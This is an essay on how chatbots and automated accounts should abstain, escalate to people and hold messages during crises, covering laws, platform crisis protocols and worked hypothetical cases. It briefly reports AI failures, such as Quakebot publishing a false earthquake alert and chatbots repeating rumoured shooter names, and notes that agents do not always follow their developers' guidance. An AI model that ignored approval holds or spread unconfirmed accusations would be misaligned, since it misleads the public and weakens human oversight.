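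Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system prompt made models abstain more, though they doubted that it improved the underlying reasoning. A deployer can add such a prompt with little effort. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) uses the variation among several sampled answers to decide whether to reply, ask what the user means or abstain. This improved accuracy in all six models tested, whereas ordinary prompting hardly ever led them to ask or abstain. The method still did not reliably distinguish ambiguous questions from invented answers.

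Sampling several answers to the same question and comparing them would catch some errors about breaking news and miss others. Google's overviews named Boeing in one answer about the Air India crash and Airbus in the next, and a system that checked for such disagreement could have declined to answer. But after Charlie Kirk's death, a chatbot might have wrongly named Michael Mallinson as the shooter in every sampled answer, because they all drew on the same rumour.

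## When a person should decide

When software can't answer a question and waiting won't help, it can pass the question to a person. That helps only if someone on duty is more likely than the software to answer correctly. This is harder in a crisis, because more messages need a decision and the staff may know little more than the public does.

### Asking first and handing over

An agent can escalate by asking its deployer before it publishes something, or by handing a member of the public over to a human representative. A company may be able to offer only one. For example, an airline might have 50 people answering its phones but nobody who can approve a public statement at night.

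Asking first requires a named person with the authority to decide. A request sent to "the communications team" can sit unread because everyone assumes a colleague has dealt with it. A rota should name one person on duty and a deputy.

The request should also contain the facts needed to decide, so that the person on duty can answer quickly without looking for them. Suppose a wolf has escaped from a zoo, and at 9:40 p.m. a visitor asks the zoo's account whether anyone has caught it. The agent could send the duty manager the question, its draft reply, and the latest police statement with the time it was issued. It should add that if nobody answers by 9:50, it will post only the police's phone number.

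Someone has to choose, before the emergency, what the agent does by default if the manager doesn't reply. If the default is to publish the draft, silence counts as approval, even when the manager is asleep. Withholding the draft is usually safer, although people near the zoo still need to know whom to call.

When a chatbot hands a customer over to a person, the company should say when someone will reply, because silence leaves the customer with the original problem. The customer also should not lose money by waiting. If an airline's refund waiver ends at 8 p.m. and a passenger asks for a person at 7:30, the representative who calls back at 9 should still honour it.

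The representative also needs the power to fix the problem. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a commentary on customer service chatbots, that handing a complaint to a person doesn't help if that person can't reverse a charge or reach anyone who can. Brinsa also criticises "containment", the share of conversations that never reach an employee. A customer who gives up counts as a success on that measure, so a manager judged by it has a reason to make handovers difficult.

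Software pricing can also affect when a person takes over. Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Its customers therefore don't pay Zendesk for the AI's failed attempt, though they still pay the employee who takes over.

### Learning to defer

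Researchers in machine learning have studied when a system should pass a case to a person. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to decide because it is too likely to be wrong. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel extended the idea in *Predict Responsibly* (2018) by also considering how often the person receiving the case is wrong, an approach they called learning to defer.

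Let *m* be the expected harm from the machine's errors on a case, *h* the expected harm from the person's errors, and *c* the cost of asking, all in the same units. The machine should hand over the case when

*m* > *h* + *c*.

Suppose a wrong answer about a refund does 100 units of harm. An airline's chatbot gets such questions wrong 12% of the time and a representative 4% of the time, so the expected harm is 12 units if the chatbot answers (*m*) and 4 if the representative does (*h*). If the burden of asking a representative equals 5 units of harm, the chatbot should hand the question over, because 12 is more than 4 + 5. For a question about baggage allowances, the error rates might be 2% and 1%. With the same harm per error and the same burden, the chatbot should answer, because 2 is less than 1 + 5.

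In a storm, the wait for a representative might raise the cost of asking to 30 units. Under the rule, the chatbot would then answer the refund question itself, with the same 12% chance of error. Like the formula for waiting, this rule covers only two options. The chatbot could instead link to the airline's latest refund notice, state when the airline issued it, and offer a callback.

Comparing the person's error rate with the chatbot's prevents escalations that wouldn't improve the answer. An hour after a shooting, a hotel's night manager is no more likely than its chatbot to know who the gunman was. The chatbot should say that the police have not named anyone, and leave the manager free for decisions that staff can make better than it can, such as whether to cancel the evening's party.

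A system can learn from past cases when to leave a decision to a person. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave a classifier the extra option of asking an expert. Its training data included the expert's answers as well as the correct ones, and training rewarded choosing that option on cases the expert got right. The method depends on new cases resembling past ones, which is an unreliable assumption after an unprecedented event.

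A company can start with a much simpler rule, which is to send billing disputes straight to staff. Brinsa cites a 2023 Gartner survey in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. The rule is sensible for chatbots like those, but current ones may do better, and a full comparison would also need the staff's success rate.

The rule requires an estimate of the model's own error, which is difficult to get for language models. For example, methods based on a model's confidence were hardly better than guessing at spotting outdated facts.

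Tests of customer service agents don't establish how well the agents decide when to hand a customer over to a person. In τ-bench, which the company Sierra introduced in 2024, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. It follows a written policy and can transfer a customer to a person. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and later models do much better. But *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues, reports that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks, because the correct result in those tasks was to leave the booking unchanged. A good score therefore doesn't show that the agent recognised which cases needed a person.

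Data from real use are a little more encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that its programming agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as users interrupted it. The study doesn't establish that the agent asked at the right moments, and a programmer who is already working with an agent is much easier to reach than a press officer in the middle of the night.

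### What developers tell their agents

In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic advises special caution before potentially destructive actions, because the moment just before such an action is when stopping for a person's confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Since stopping can waste a lot of time, Anthropic also says Claude should look for ways to ask a question while continuing with other work, or make choices that someone can reverse later.

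Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, an agent should similarly stay within the scope of autonomy agreed with the user and limit side effects, especially irreversible ones. If it is unsure whether the user would accept a side effect, it should check.

Neither text is mainly about social media, but their reasoning applies well to public posts. Deleting a post doesn't remove the screenshots, as *The New Yorker* found. Private drafts are easy to discard, so an agent can prepare ten without asking anyone, then ask for one decision before publishing.

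Under the constitution, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should point them to emergency services when someone's life is at risk. Both apply whatever the deployer's instructions, so a company shouldn't use Claude to keep a customer talking when Claude can't help them.

These documents describe what the developers want, but agents don't always comply. The publishing system should therefore enforce any approval requirement, as with a hold.

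### Quakebot and the earthquake of 1925

On 21 June 2017, the *Los Angeles Times* mistakenly reported the Santa Barbara earthquake of 29 June 1925 as a new magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Isla Vista, on the California coast about 100 miles from Los Angeles.

The error began when a researcher at the California Institute of Technology corrected the recorded location of the old earthquake. The US Geological Survey's system sent the revision to subscribers as a new alert, dated 2025. Quakebot, the newspaper's program for turning these alerts into articles, then wrote the story.

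Quakebot originally needed a person to publish its articles. When an earthquake woke its creator, Ken Schwencke, in March 2014, he found the article waiting, glanced at it and published it. But in 2017 the newspaper said in a correction that it had deleted an "automated tweet", so software sent at least the tweet.

The alert gave a date eight years in the future. An editor who read it carefully would probably have noticed, but a single line of code could also catch the error, at any hour, by rejecting any earthquake with a future date. Deployers should use such checks wherever they can, and reserve people's time for errors that software can't recognise.

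Asking an editor about every earthquake above magnitude 6 might still be sensible. They are rare in California, so the requests would take little time. But readers most need a fast report when the earthquake is real, and the editor may be taking cover. If nobody answered within two minutes, Quakebot could publish a fixed text saying that the Geological Survey had issued an alert and that the newspaper had not confirmed it. That text would have been true even in 2017, when the alert was false, although it would still have frightened people in Santa Barbara.

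### Why review collapses in a surge

Ten reviewers who spend three minutes on each message can clear 200 an hour. If a disaster brings in 900 an hour, the backlog grows by 700 an hour. After two hours it reaches 1,400 messages, which would take the reviewers seven hours to clear even if no more arrived.

A team that seems to have plenty of reviewers on a normal day can take more than a day to recover from a two-hour surge. If new messages then fall to an ordinary 150 an hour, the reviewers reduce the backlog by only 50 an hour and need 28 hours to clear it. By then, most of the replies they approve will be useless.

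To keep up with 900 messages an hour, the company would need 45 reviewers. Ten reviewers could spend only 40 seconds on each message, which may be long enough to spot a slur but not to check whether a hospital is still accepting patients.

During a surge, people should therefore make one decision for each type of message. If most of the 1,400 waiting messages contain the same dozen questions, such as whether a concert is still on or how to get a refund, a manager who spends ten minutes on each question can approve all 12 answers in two hours. Starting with the most common questions would clear much of the backlog far sooner.

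Some messages won't fit any class. If these make up 5% of the 1,400, the ten reviewers can read all 70 in 21 minutes. With 900 new messages an hour, another 45 would need individual attention each hour, well within what the team can handle.

One bad ruling affects every message in its class. The reply "we're glad you're safe" might suit nearly everyone who writes to the concert venue, but also go to a woman whose brother is missing. Before applying a ruling, a reviewer should read a random sample of the messages it covers. If the reply is wrong for one message in ten, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one such message (1 − 0.9³⁰). A rarer problem could easily be absent from the sample, so the software should also set aside any message containing words such as "missing" or "died".

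A ruling needs an expiry time too. "The concert is going ahead" may be correct at noon and dangerous at three.

### Reviewers who approve too readily

Even with enough time, people may accept what a machine suggests. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

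These effects are large for trained professionals, but a breast scan can be hard to interpret, and an unsure doctor has some reason to defer. Anyone who knew about the Aurora shooting would have seen the problem with "Good morning, shooters". The radiologists' results are a better guide to factual drafts, where a plausible wrong figure looks much like the right one.

Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. If reviewers of public messages missed 30% of harmful ones, and 1% of 900 messages an hour were harmful, they would let through about three harmful messages an hour.

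Human review can still help. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 paper by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, but where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either. This supports asking staff about tone or their own company's intentions, where they have knowledge the software lacks, rather than having them approve facts they can't check.

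Companies can also change how they ask reviewers to check a draft. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when the software made them think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the suggestion. Participants liked these versions least. A publisher could show reviewers the question and the latest facts before the draft, at least for messages that could do serious harm.

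Airport scanners sometimes insert a false image of a weapon into a bag's X-ray to check whether the operator notices. A deployer could also test its reviewers this way, by adding a few bad drafts to the review queue and using software to block their publication. If reviewers approve most of these drafts, the company learns, before a real mistake is published, that its review is a formality.

Someone who approves fewer individual steps may still be supervising carefully. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, new users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching the whole task, much as a manager in a surge has to move from approving single messages to approving classes of messages.

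### The right to reach a person

California's governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), such a business must let customers ask for a person during its regular hours. It must then make a "good faith effort" to connect them within 15 minutes or give them a specific appointment within one business day.

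Once connected, the customer should not wait more than 15 minutes at a time, or more than an hour in total. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

The bill originally would have required companies to provide a person within five minutes, according to a January announcement from the office of its author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026). The Reason Foundation, a libertarian research group, called the time limits too rigid in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026). Fifteen minutes is still longer than most customers want to wait. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) quotes one company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than use an AI assistant immediately,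 but fewer than a third of them would wait more than five minutes.

The final text defines a "customer service agent" as a natural person who provides service or support, but it doesn't require that person to have any power to resolve the problem. In June, a coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, asked lawmakers whether any live representative would do or only a qualified one. Judging by the definition, almost any would, so a company could comply by connecting a customer within 15 minutes to someone who can only take notes.

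New York City's proposal would also cover smaller companies. Published by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection on 20 October 2026, it would apply to companies of any size doing business in the city if "all or substantially all" of the communication in their customer service systems comes from technology, including old telephone menus. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) lists fines of $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. Violators would also owe restitution to the people they harmed. The rule is not yet in force, and the public can comment until 18 December, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026).

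Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, reported that businesses would have to connect people to a human quickly. Brinsa's more detailed account describes a weaker rule, under which a business that offers no route to a person would be presumed in violation but could try to prove otherwise. The business could avoid the presumption by offering a single step, such as "Press 0", that puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, it could offer an alternative, such as an email address or a callback with a stated timeframe.

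The city would also make businesses count how many customers had already been through the automated system in the previous 72 hours. That count is a useful check on containment, because a customer who comes back the next day probably didn't get an answer the first time.

### When thousands of people call at once

Suppose a storm closes an airport, and at 9 a.m. 3,000 customers ask an airline's chatbot for a person. The airline has 40 representatives, and each call takes eight minutes. Eighty customers reach someone within 15 minutes, and the last gets through at about 6:50 p.m.

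California's law allows the airline to give the other 2,920 customers appointments. A passenger whose flight leaves at noon could receive one for 5 p.m., which would meet the time limit but come too late to help. A Texan stranded in Los Angeles might have no right to reach a person, because the law protects only people whose account address is in California.

The airline may also be excused for missing the limits. The June version of the bill excused only unforeseen circumstances beyond a company's reasonable control, and CalChamber's coalition asked lawmakers to make clear that these included outages and power shutoffs. The final law also excuses "extraordinary or emergency situations", including local or statewide emergencies and computer system failures. This makes sense because no airline can employ enough people all year to handle its worst day.

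But the limits of that excuse are unclear. If a company received 3,000 angry calls because of its own offensive post, rather than a storm or an outage, a court would have to decide whether the situation was extraordinary. The excuse also applies only if the emergency caused the delay. If an airline had dismissed half of its representatives in the spring, a prosecutor could argue that it would have been short of staff even without the storm.

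Under New York's proposal, the same airline would have to tell customers that the wait was up to ten hours, or offer one of the alternatives. It could probably comply by giving an email address. But the proposal would also prohibit repeatedly and unreasonably answering customers with irrelevant or erroneous information. If the chatbot kept quoting refund rules that the airline had changed that morning, the airline might be fined even if it had given an email address.

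So both laws would give customers a place in a queue, but neither would ensure a decision before their flights leave. The airline can do more by making one decision for all the affected customers. If a manager decides at 9:10 that everyone booked through the closed airport may change flights for free, the chatbot can make most of the changes. If that satisfies 85% of the customers, 450 still need a person, and the 40 representatives can reach all of them in about an hour and a half. They should start with the passengers whose flights leave soonest.

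## A combined policy tested on difficult cases

When a storm closes its airport, an airline needs to pause its advertisements, give passengers partial answers marked with the date while managers settle the refund rules, and pass the hardest cases to staff. The airline has to decide beforehand how these measures fit together, because nobody will have time once 3,000 customers are waiting. Technology companies already have similar plans for moderating what their users post. The record of those plans is the nearest thing to a test of a combined policy, although an organization that runs a chatbot or automated account has far more control over its own messages than a platform has over a stranger's video.

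### Two existing protocols

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), through which technology companies cooperate against terrorist content, developed its *Content Incident Protocol* after a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. The protocol applied only if the attack was real, the attacker or an accomplice had filmed it, the video showed murder or attempted murder, and the video was spreading on members' platforms or was certain to. GIFCT's Operating Board then had to make a formal decision. After that, members shared hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files, so that each company could find copies of the video on its own service.

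This was the highest of three levels. At the lowest, members received only briefings (Schwieter, 2022, *Online crisis protocols*). At the middle level, they shared hashes of an attacker's material without activating the full protocol. The protocol ended when members confirmed that the amount of material and its likely impact had clearly fallen.

The shooting in Buffalo, New York, on 14 May 2022 began at 2:30 p.m., and GIFCT activated the protocol at 4:52 p.m., according to ADL, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism. The streaming service Twitch had cut off the gunman's broadcast within two minutes, but people had already copied it. Counter Extremism Project's *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online* reports that the video drew more than three million views and that some Facebook links to it stayed up for as long as nine hours. By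 the next evening, GIFCT members had added 740 images and 130 videos to the shared database, according to GIFCT figures that ADL cited.

Nobody knows how many views the video would have had without the protocol. But many people watched it on smaller services like Streamable, and Schwieter notes that such services often don't belong to GIFCT. Similarly, if a company pauses its main account but forgets a branch's scheduler, the branch's posts may still go out.

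GIFCT ended the Buffalo activation after almost 26 hours (GIFCT, 2022) and one for a shooting in Louisville, Kentucky, after 16 hours (GIFCT, 2023). Both times it considered how long ago the violence had stopped and what members reported about new uploads. Deciding when to end an activation still takes judgement, but the number of new uploads can at least be counted.

A trigger can also depend on a fact that nobody knows yet, such as an attacker's motive, which is often among the last to emerge. Researchers at ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, found footage of a livestreamed shooting in Indiana spreading easily on X and Facebook. They could not tell whether GIFCT had activated its protocol, but suspected that the lack of a clear ideological motive had kept it from doing so.

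In September 2025 GIFCT replaced its levels with three types of activation that it calls "non-hierarchical". One covers material filmed by attackers, and another covers attackers who had a large online presence but filmed nothing. The third, the Incident Advisory, is for events with an "extremely unclear information environment", according to GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework*. GIFCT used it after the killing of Charlie Kirk and after the Bondi Beach attack.

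GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 27 activations in the six and a half years before the change and 29 in the 13 months after it. The wider categories probably explain much of the increase, though attacks may also have become more common. A broad trigger is workable only if each activation requires little work, and an advisory mainly involves sharing information.

Meta's Crisis Policy Protocol is harder to assess. Meta created it on the advice of the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions. *Crisis Policy Protocol* (2022) gives the protocol's purpose but no triggers, levels or rule for ending it. Meta (2025) adds that staff first assess offline events, which can lead them to designate a crisis, and then look for risks on Meta's platforms. They can issue guidance to reviewers, move staff, or change the product, for example by letting only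 friends and family comment on posts. Meta put the conflict that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 at the protocol's "highest level" and ended the temporary product changes the next year.

After the Southport murders of 29 July 2024, riots lasted from 30 July to 7 August. Meta designated the United Kingdom a high-risk location from 6 to 20 August, so the extra restrictions covered only the last two days of the riots. The Oversight Board, in *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025), called this too late. It asked Meta to choose core criteria that would activate the protocol immediately. Meta declined, arguing that its existing framework balances speed with consistency and leaves room to adapt.

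Meta has a point, because a criterion as broad as "a fatal attack" would keep the protocol active almost permanently. A narrower criterion, such as a police denial of a widely shared accusation, could have worked in Southport, where it would have activated the protocol at noon on 30 July. Meanwhile, Meta's fact-checkers did label some posts containing the false name within hours.

Activating a protocol may also change little. Meta's protocol was already active in June 2025 when a fake video of destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa passed 700,000 views. Six users reported the video, but nobody at Meta reviewed it until a user appealed to the Oversight Board. The Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* reports that activating the protocol had not changed Meta's automated moderation.

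### A proposed policy

The policy below is an untested proposal. It sorts messages by kind because a deployer knows a message's kind immediately, whereas the severity of an event may be unclear for hours. Full Fact's *Framework for Information Incidents* uses five levels of severity but acknowledges that judging them is partly subjective.

| Kind of message | Default action | Who may override it | Release condition |
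|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Hold from the first alarm | Duty manager | Someone has reread the queue with the news in mind |
| Humour | Hold from the first alarm, including jokes in a chatbot's replies | Duty manager | Someone has reread every joke and removed any that touch on the event |
| Service information | Answer from a source updated since the event. If there is none, delay for up to 30 minutes, then send a dated partial answer and a contact | Head of the service | Staff have confirmed the current rules and times |
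| Safety notice | Publish at once, in wording approved beforehand, with the source and an expiry time | Safety officer, who may correct or withdraw it | None, because the hold does not apply |
| Factual verdict | Give the confirmed facts with their source and time, and abstain on the rest | Editor on duty | The responsible authority or two independent news organizations have confirmed the fact |
| Statement about a named person | Hold anything that concerns a crime, death or scandal, and escalate it | Editor on duty, never the agent or a user | The police, a court, the family or the person has confirmed it on the record |

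Any employee, or the detector alone, can start the holds on promotion and humour. The rules for factual verdicts and named people apply every day, so they still work if the alarm is late. If a message fits two rows, the stricter one applies. The publishing system enforces these rules. In a small organization, one person may hold every role.

A hold can end before the event is over. Meta (2023) similarly closes its temporary crisis centres once its ordinary teams can cope, even if the conflict continues.

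### A joke account and a rumoured death

An automated account posts a joke every hour about a 79-year-old rock singer who keeps announcing farewell tours. Shortly after 9 p.m., a rumour spreads that he has died. Posts combining his name with "died" set off the alarm, and the jokes stop. The account doesn't mention the rumour because neither his family nor his manager has confirmed it.

If the singer appears alive on video at 11:30 p.m., the account has skipped only two jokes, or ten if its owner sleeps until 7:30, which is a trivial loss. But followers may notice that the hourly posts have stopped and take this as confirmation that he is dead. A notice that the jokes have paused might only strengthen that impression. The false alarm also shows pranksters that they can silence the account with a fake report of a death.

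If the singer really has died, the owner has to decide when to resume, because the policy doesn't settle it. Every joke is about him, so an owner who reread the queue would remove them all. Some fans would enjoy the farewell-tour jokes as a tribute the next day, while others would still find them cruel a year later.

### An airline chatbot after another carrier's crash

At 4 p.m., another airline's plane crashes at an airport that both airlines use. The chatbot drops its upgrade offers and cheerful sign-off. It uses the live departures board to answer questions about delays, and gives the other airline's emergency number to anyone looking for a relative. If someone asks about the cause, it says investigators have not announced one.

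Suppose the alarm was false and the smoke came from a fire drill. If the chatbot normally sells 30 upgrades an hour at $40 each, a two-hour hold costs at most $2,400. The true cost is lower because some passengers will buy the upgrade later.

The policy handles one obvious question badly. An hour after a crash, a passenger asks, "Do I fly on the same kind of plane?" The aircraft type is on the booking page, so it is service information, but the passenger also seems to be asking whether that type is safe. If the chatbot applies the stricter row, it might abstain, and the airline would seem to be hiding something. A better answer would name the aircraft type and add that nobody yet knows the cause. If many passengers then ask to change flights, a manager should make one decision for all of them.

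### A fact-checking bot asked to name an attacker

At 8 p.m. a man stabs several people at a market. The police arrest someone but don't name him. By 10 p.m. thousands of posts accuse a local teacher, and users ask a fact-checking bot whether he did it. The bot replies that the police have arrested a man and have not named him.

The teacher was refereeing a televised volleyball match 200 miles away, and the bot has found the recording. But a reply clearing him still concerns a named person and a crime, so the publishing system holds it and sends it to the duty editor, who already has 300 requests. Meanwhile, the bot keeps giving the same cautious answer, which many people take to mean that the rumour could be true. At midnight, some of them break the teacher's windows. By the time the editor reads the held reply at 1 a.m., 5,000 people have received the cautious answer.

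Following the policy has done harm here, because the bot had good evidence but couldn't use it to defend the teacher, even though the people spreading the rumour could name him. The Oversight Board saw a comparable imbalance in Meta's rules on the Syrian conflict, which allowed calls for violence against some warring parties but not others. It warned of "information asymmetries that put users at risk" and asked Meta for a way to reduce them during a crisis.

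The policy needs an exception for cases where two independent sources place an accused person elsewhere at the time of an attack. The bot should be able to tell this to anyone who has already named him, without waiting for the editor. A forged alibi could then clear a guilty man, which is usually less harmful than leaving an innocent man exposed. It could be more harmful if the attacker is still free and people need to avoid him.

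If there was no attack and witnesses had seen a film crew at work, the policy would do almost no harm, because the bot would have reported only that the police had not confirmed a stabbing. The case is harder if a government minister names a suspect and the police refuse to comment. The minister's statement is news, but by repeating it the bot would spread an accusation that the police haven't confirmed.

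### A charity whose hashtag turns mocking

A food bank asks donors to post photographs of their shopping with the hashtag #OneMoreTin. Its agent thanks everyone who does, about 40 people an hour, and adds a donation link. Then a newspaper reports that the charity's director spent $9,000 on a flight. Within an hour, half the photographs show champagne and caviar, and the agent is still thanking everyone who posts.

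The number of posts hasn't risen, so a detector that only counts them raises no alarm. Complaints are a better trigger. Meta's staff consider a rise in user reports, among other signals, before they designate a crisis, according to Meta's *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024). The charity could stop the automatic thanks after, say, five angry replies in an hour, though the agent will have embarrassed it at least five times by then. The agent would still tell people where the food bank is and when it opens.

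A false alarm would matter more to the charity than to the joke account. If a comedian's fans were only being silly for an afternoon, a three-hour hold would delay thank-you messages to about 120 people. Most of them would be sincere, and some might have donated through the link.

The policy doesn't cover what to do if the mockery continues for months. Even if someone rereads the messages and finds nothing wrong with them, the hashtag is still ruined. The charity should probably abandon it and thank donors by email. The agent can't answer the criticism either, because only the charity's trustees can explain the flight, and a vague reply from software would make matters worse.

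### A retailer with customers in two countries

A clothes retailer has one Portuguese-language account for customers in Portugal and Brazil. A ferry sinks near Lisbon, killing 60 people, and Portugal declares three days of mourning. In Brazil, it is the first day of the retailer's biggest sale.

With separate accounts, the retailer would pause promotions in Portugal and continue them in Brazil. With a shared account, the policy pauses them for everyone. If 70% of the followers are Brazilian and 30% are Portuguese, pausing them is worthwhile only if a badly timed advertisement harms each Portuguese follower more than 7 ÷ 3, or about 2.3, times as much as a timely one benefits each Brazilian follower. The retailer is unlikely to know that ratio, but it can avoid the problem by splitting the account in advance.

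A manager in São Paulo may not realise how deeply the sinking has affected people in Portugal, so someone there also needs the authority to start the hold. Meta (2026) reports a similar use of local knowledge in 2025, when it designated the fighting in the Democratic Republic of Congo as a crisis after local partner organizations warned of escalating violence.

Now suppose the alarm came from football fans writing that Portugal was "in mourning" after a defeat. If the account brings in $50,000 of sales over a 24-hour day, a six-hour hold could lose the retailer up to $12,500 in sales, mostly in Brazil. It is also unclear when a real period of mourning ends. The official three days might pass while divers are still recovering bodies, and the retailer would have to judge whether its customers were ready for a sale.

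### Two simpler rivals

A deployer could instead stop everything after an alarm until a person restarts the agent. Or it could let a language model read the news and decide what to do with each message.

| Case | Full stop | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Joke account | Works as well as the combined policy, with less effort | Probably stops the jokes, but may take the rumour for a joke |
| Airline chatbot | Leaves passengers without answers about their own flights | Probably answers the aircraft question well, but may speculate about the cause |
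| Fact-checking bot | Accuses nobody, but also withholds news of the arrest and cannot clear the teacher | May clear the teacher or may accuse him |
| Charity | Stops the thanks, but also hides the food bank's opening hours | May notice the mockery before anyone complains, but may snub sincere donors |
| Retailer | Loses the sale in Brazil and leaves customers there without help with orders | Can adapt private replies to each country, but not posts on a shared account |

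One person can order a full stop in a minute, and nobody has to decide whether a message is a promotion or a service notice. The owner of the joke account should choose it. But it does too much damage for the airline, and staff who know this may hesitate to use it, which would delay stopping any messages at all.

The argument for letting the model decide is strongest where the policy is crude, as in the aircraft and teacher cases. The best current models would probably handle both better than a fixed table, and much better than Grok handled similar questions in 2025. But if the model gets the event wrong, the same error also affects its decision about whether to speak.

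Suppose a model free to answer clears the teacher in 95% of conversations, abstains in 4% and accuses him in 1%. Of the 5,000 people who ask, 4,750 learn that he is innocent and 50 read that he did it. Under the original policy, both numbers are zero until the editor acts. The model might still do more good overall, but any of those 50 people could post a screenshot of a fact-checker confirming the rumour. The exception for alibis would give the bot most of the model's advantage here with less risk of accusing him.

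A deployer can also combine the policy with the model by letting the model be stricter than the table but never more permissive. The charity's agent could then stop thanking people as soon as it recognised the champagne as mockery, without waiting for five complaints. This would not have helped the teacher, because clearing him would have required the model to say more than the policy allowed.
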